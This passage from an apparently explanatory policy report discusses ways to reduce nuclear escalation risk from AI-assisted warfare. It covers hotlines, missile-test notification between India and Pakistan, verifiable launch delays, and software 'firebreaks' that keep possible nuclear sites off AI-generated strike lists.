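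The military drawback is that a real attack could destroy most of the United States' 400 or so land-based missiles in their silos, leaving it to rely on submarines and any bombers that had taken off. Chambers and colleagues' argument that prompt launch deters attack is stronger for a country whose submarines might be found. A small nuclear power next to its enemy could lose everything by waiting.

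Whether a rival can verify the extra time depends on how a government creates it. A rival can't see an instruction telling a president to wait, but it might be able to confirm that warheads are in storage if inspectors can visit or satellites can monitor the roads between the depots and the launchers. Visible storage is also dangerous in a crisis, because each side would be watching for the other to move its warheads out, and either might act first.

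Officers would also have to spend the extra time on checking, which they did not do with the time Maven saved in the war with Iran. A government might have to order them to check.

### Hotlines

A leader can sometimes learn more from a telephone call than from any sensor, because only the other side knows whether a launch was a mistake. Hotlines are cheap, and on 10 May 2025 senior Indian and Pakistani officers used theirs to agree on the ceasefire. But hotlines help only if officials choose to use them. In 2022, Indian officials did not use the available lines while the stray BrahMos missile was in the air. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

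AI gives states new things to discuss on such calls. Two navies could tell each other in peacetime which kinds of vessel return fire automatically, and agree to report within minutes when a vessel has done so by mistake. This could stop a commander from mistaking an automatic response for a deliberate one, though it would not make a machine less likely to fire.

The caller may be lying, since a government that had just launched an attack would also want to call it an accident. The call is more believable when the other side can check some of the details, such as the flight path and the moment of impact, and when the launch involves one missile rather than fifty.

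Notification agreements reduce the need to call. India and Pakistan have told each other about ballistic missile tests in advance since 2005. Extending their agreement to cruise missiles such as the BrahMos would be a small, practical step. Each side could easily verify compliance because it would see any test the other had not announced. The extension would not have prevented the accidental launch of 2022, since India could not have announced a launch it had not planned.

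### Barriers between conventional software and nuclear command

Kimball also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He doesn't specify a design, and a barrier could go in at least two places.

One safeguard could be built into the targeting software, which could keep any site that might have a nuclear role off the strike list until an officer who knows the opponent's nuclear forces approves it. This would address the fear that approval has moved to a major who doesn't know what a missile battery carries. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 targets on the first day of a war are flagged this way and each review takes ten minutes. One specialist could review them all in a little over eight hours, and three specialists could finish in under three hours, which is a small delay compared with the harm a mistaken strike could do.

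The main weakness is that the software depends on up-to-date records. If nobody has recorded that warheads arrived at a base last month, the software can't flag the base, as with the school in Minab. A barrier also gives the opponent a reason to place ordinary launchers beside nuclear ones for protection. Commanders may also override the barrier, as they reportedly overrode the warnings about outdated records in Iran.

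India and Pakistan already have a rough model for sharing such records. Under an agreement signed in 1988, each promises not to attack the other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. The agreement covers reactors, fuel plants and stores of nuclear material, but doesn't name missile bases or command posts, so it would not clearly have protected Nur Khan air base. Adding command posts would be hard because each government would have to reveal the locations it most wants to hide. It could limit the list to sites its enemy certainly knows already.

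The other barrier would separate conventional intelligence from nuclear command. Any report AI helped produce would carry a label showing its source, and officers could not use it in a warning assessment until a person had checked the evidence behind it. This would help with the problem of unrecorded sources and make it easier to notice when two reports came from the same model. It would also slow useful intelligence, and it conflicts with Strategic Command's wish to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more closely.

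A rival couldn't inspect either barrier in wartime, but it could see what was being hit. If a country struck hundreds of targets in a week but no known nuclear sites, its rival would have some evidence that the restraint was deliberate. One mistaken strike on a missile base could undo that impression, and the government responsible would need someone to answer the hotline.
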